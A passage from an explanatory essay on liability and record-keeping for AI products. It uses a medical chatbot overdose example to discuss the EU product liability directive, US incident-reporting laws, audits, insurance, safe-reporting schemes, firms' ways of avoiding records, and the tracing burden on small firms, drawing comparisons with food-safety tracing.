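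1. The patient gives the court enough evidence to make the claim plausible, perhaps a screenshot and the hospital's notes.
2. The court orders the firm to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets.
3. If the firm doesn't comply, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The firm can still try to prove otherwise.

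CMS, a law firm, reports that many respondents to a public consultation called the burden of proof an obstacle under the old system. The new rules can shift some of that burden even when the defendant has not withheld evidence. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect. An overdose after advice to take a weekly drug daily would probably qualify. The National Law Review explains that a court can also presume a defect, causation or both when technical complexity makes proof "excessively difficult", but the patient must still show that the presumed defect or causation is likely.

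### Records that never existed

A firm has to disclose only evidence "at its disposal". If the software firm never logged its conversations, it could say it is withholding nothing. The 90% chance of liability in the example above assumes that courts treat missing records much like withheld ones, which the directive doesn't generally require.

Courts must presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging equipment. The AI Act's logging duty could therefore affect who wins a lawsuit, but it has not yet taken effect. Until it does, a firm that keeps no logs may be in a better position than one that keeps them and refuses to share them.

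US courts may be less forgiving of missing precautions. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found the omission negligent because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. By this reasoning, an AI company couldn't excuse poor logging by saying that its competitors do the same. The comparison is imperfect because a receiver could have helped the crew avoid the loss, while a log helps prevent an injury only if somebody reads it in time.

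### Sellers that can't name their supplier

The directive also penalises sellers that don't know where their products came from. If the patient can't identify a responsible company in the EU, they can ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable. This rule could apply to some of the resellers that offer well-known models without saying where the answers come from. To answer such a request, they would need only a record of their immediate supplier, which US food companies already keep.

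If a product was made outside the EU, the patient can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative, according to the European Parliament. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer.

The student who made the medical model would probably not be liable, because the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The software firm would be liable for the finished chatbot, including the part it got from the student. That gives the firm a strong reason to test the file and find out who made it before building a product on it.

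National parliaments have to write these rules into their own laws, and at least one, Austria's, is late. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's draft law was out for comment until 12 November. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, the government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament. People generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so Austrian patients may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

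The Commission had also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including how to assign responsibility along the AI supply chain. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the political parties that usually support the Commission are divided over whether to bring such rules back.

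### Buyers that insist on records

Large customers can demand records without waiting for a new law. Golan and colleagues describe how Walmart and Target built their own tracking systems and required suppliers to use them. Fast-food chains tested meat, audited their suppliers, and rewarded or dropped them according to the results.

Customers have more reason to monitor their suppliers when they are liable themselves. Britain's Food Safety Act of 1990 made retailers responsible for the safety of the food they sold. If a manufacturer caused a problem, the retailer could no longer simply rely on the manufacturer's guarantee. It had to show that it had monitored its supplies or suppliers. Hobbs writes that this encouraged retailers to form closer and longer relationships with suppliers, which made monitoring easier.

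A similar rule could make the clinic responsible unless it had checked that the software firm kept version records. A small clinic has little influence over its supplier, but a hospital group or a national health service could refuse to buy a chatbot that doesn't log a version hash with every answer. App stores could require the same of medical apps, and cloud companies of customers who run models on their machines.

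This works only if the buyer cares about the records. A cloud company earns money from every customer it accepts and may lose business to a less demanding competitor. An app store that checks only when a developer first submits an app won't know whether logging is still on a year later.

### Fines and reporting deadlines

Three US states have passed laws requiring large AI developers to report serious incidents or submit to audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires reports within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require them within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

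A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at New York's $500 million threshold, and less than the $4 million that disclosure could add to a firm's expected liability in the example above. A company that cared only about money would therefore stay silent even if it were certain to be fined. To remove the advantage of silence through damages alone, courts would have to make silent firms that lose pay $50 million instead of $10 million, because only one silent firm in ten would lose.

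Raising the chance of detection may work better. US food companies have seldom faced penalties. Hobbs cites research suggesting that fewer than 0.01% of foodborne illness cases lead to litigation. PulseNet, a US network of public health laboratories, compares the bacteria that made patients ill, which has made it much easier to connect patients who live far apart. It prevents about 276,000 illnesses a year, according to Ohio State University's *EHE's Robert Scharff examines impact of CDC's PulseNet*.

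Scharff and his co-authors credit better information for the industry and a greater threat of lawsuits and lost reputation, which led producers to change their processes (quoted in Krisberg 2016). Faster recalls prevented only about 20,000 further illnesses. These are estimates, and it is difficult to separate the network's effect from other improvements in food safety. Still, they suggest that the prospect of being identified can change what companies do long before any court fines them.

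Public health agencies, rather than food companies, built PulseNet. Golan and colleagues explain that no single firm has an incentive to monitor the nation's health to find its own unsafe products sooner. The same probably applies to an AI incident database that links reports from different hospitals to one model version.

### Audits and insurance

An auditor can test directly whether a firm can trace its outputs. Some food auditors make companies run mock recalls, in which the company must find every case of a supposedly contaminated product within a set time. An AI auditor could pick a conversation from last month and give the firm 24 hours to produce the text, the account and the model version.

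The sample can be small if the problem is common. If a firm is missing 10% of its logs, an auditor who picks 30 conversations at random has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one gap. If it is missing only 1%, the chance falls to 26%. The auditor also needs an independent list to choose from, such as the clinics' own records of conversation IDs, because the firm could leave unlogged conversations off a list it supplied itself.

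Aviation regulators go further and audit records of how companies develop aircraft software. Kierans and colleagues argue that these requirements helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. That is plausible, but aircraft software changes much more slowly than chatbots do. Auditors may also be lenient if the company they inspect chooses and pays them.

Insurers seem likely to favour tracing, since they lose money when their customers cause harm. Choices (2003), a magazine on agricultural economics, noted that liability insurers may require food companies to have tracing systems. Hobbs adds that unless premiums depend on the customer's behaviour, insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for the mistake.

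But an insurer's interest in logs depends on the law. If courts usually hold a firm without records liable, logs cut the careful firm's expected liability in the earlier example from $90,000 to $18,000 a year, and an insurer could offer a large discount to firms that keep them. If the patient has to prove everything, logs raise the expected liability from $10,000 to $18,000, and an insurer might prefer its customers to keep no logs.

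US law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues suggest using similar caps to persuade AI companies to accept certification and keep thorough safety records. They also cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good documentation could reduce a nuclear operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. However, someone else has to bear any damage above a cap.

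### Protection and payment for those who cooperate

A firm that expects punishment for every admission will admit very little. US aviation deals with this through a reporting scheme run by NASA. Pilots who unintentionally break a rule and report it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. The scheme has received more than two million reports since 1976, which shows that people will report when it is safe, though we can't tell from the count how many accidents the reports prevented.

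Fear of liability can keep a tracing system from being set up. Hobbs lists it, along with worries about privacy and confidentiality, among the reasons the US was slow to develop national cattle tracing. Keeping tracing records out of court could ease this fear, but it would deprive injured people of their best evidence. It would be fairer to reduce the regulator's fine for firms that report early and leave injured people's claims intact.

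Governments can also pay companies to keep records. China's payments for registering AI models led to many entries but gave companies no reason to keep them current. Lack of money may not be the main obstacle. Bahalou Horeh and Elbakidze describe a Taiwanese study in which knowing about a food tracing programme was the main factor in whether farmers joined it. Free logging software and clear instructions might therefore help small AI firms more than a one-time grant.

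### Ways to avoid leaving a trace

The easiest way for a firm to protect itself is to keep fewer records. It can choose a host that stores no conversations, shorten its own retention period to a week, or log the time of each answer but not the text. It may describe these choices as privacy protection, sometimes sincerely. A rule that sets minimum fields and a minimum retention period makes it easier to tell whether a firm is protecting privacy or itself, because a firm that cares about privacy can still keep version hashes and encrypt the rest.

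A firm can also put the risky product in a company with few assets. If the company that sells the chatbot has only $200,000, it can't lose more than that, however large the damages. The $40,000 incentive to keep records in the first example would then shrink to $800 a year (1% × $200,000 × 40%). Compulsory insurance would restore most of the incentive, provided the insurer charged companies more if their records were missing.

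Moving abroad helps a company less than it used to, since EU patients can sue an importer, a representative or sometimes a distributor. It still helps a company whose service patients reach directly on a foreign website, because there may be nobody in the EU to sue. Using an open-weight model doesn't protect a firm that sells the finished product, but it removes the second set of logs an outside host might have kept.

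Companies can also lobby for more time. Deadlines for the medicine, food and AI rules have all moved back by a year or more, often for good technical reasons. Each delay costs the firms that prepared on time, because they paid for systems their competitors don't yet need. Those firms may reasonably wait before preparing for the next deadline.

### The burden on small firms

Small firms have the strongest complaint about the cost of tracing, because much of it is fixed. Someone has to set up the system and answer requests whether the firm has ten customers or 10,000. If that costs $20,000 a year, it is 10% of revenue for a firm that earns $200,000 and 0.01% for one that earns $200 million. Januschewsky, who builds software alone, argues that the new liability rules matter more to small Austrian developers than the AI Act does.

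Exemptions can make a tracing rule less expensive. According to Bahalou Horeh and Elbakidze, the FDA estimated in 2020 that its proposed food tracing rule would cost $535 million a year if small retailers were partly exempt and $411 million if they were fully exempt. The full exemption would save $124 million a year, or almost a quarter.

An exemption for AI firms should depend on how many people use the product and how badly it could hurt them, rather than on revenue or staff. A food shop with little revenue sells little food, but a two-person software firm can advise a million patients. A methotrexate overdose harms a patient just as much if the advice came from a small firm's chatbot, and a small firm is less likely to have the money to compensate the patient.

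Golan and colleagues warn that forcing every company into one template can be wasteful. They prefer rules that set a result, such as a time limit for a recall, and let companies choose how to meet it. Under such rules, a small firm could avoid most of the fixed cost by buying logging from its cloud company, which could build the system once and spread the cost over thousands of customers. The EU directive also offers small developers some relief. If a larger manufacturer builds a small developer's software into its own product, the two can agree that the manufacturer won't seek repayment from the developer for a defect, though the injured person can still claim from either.
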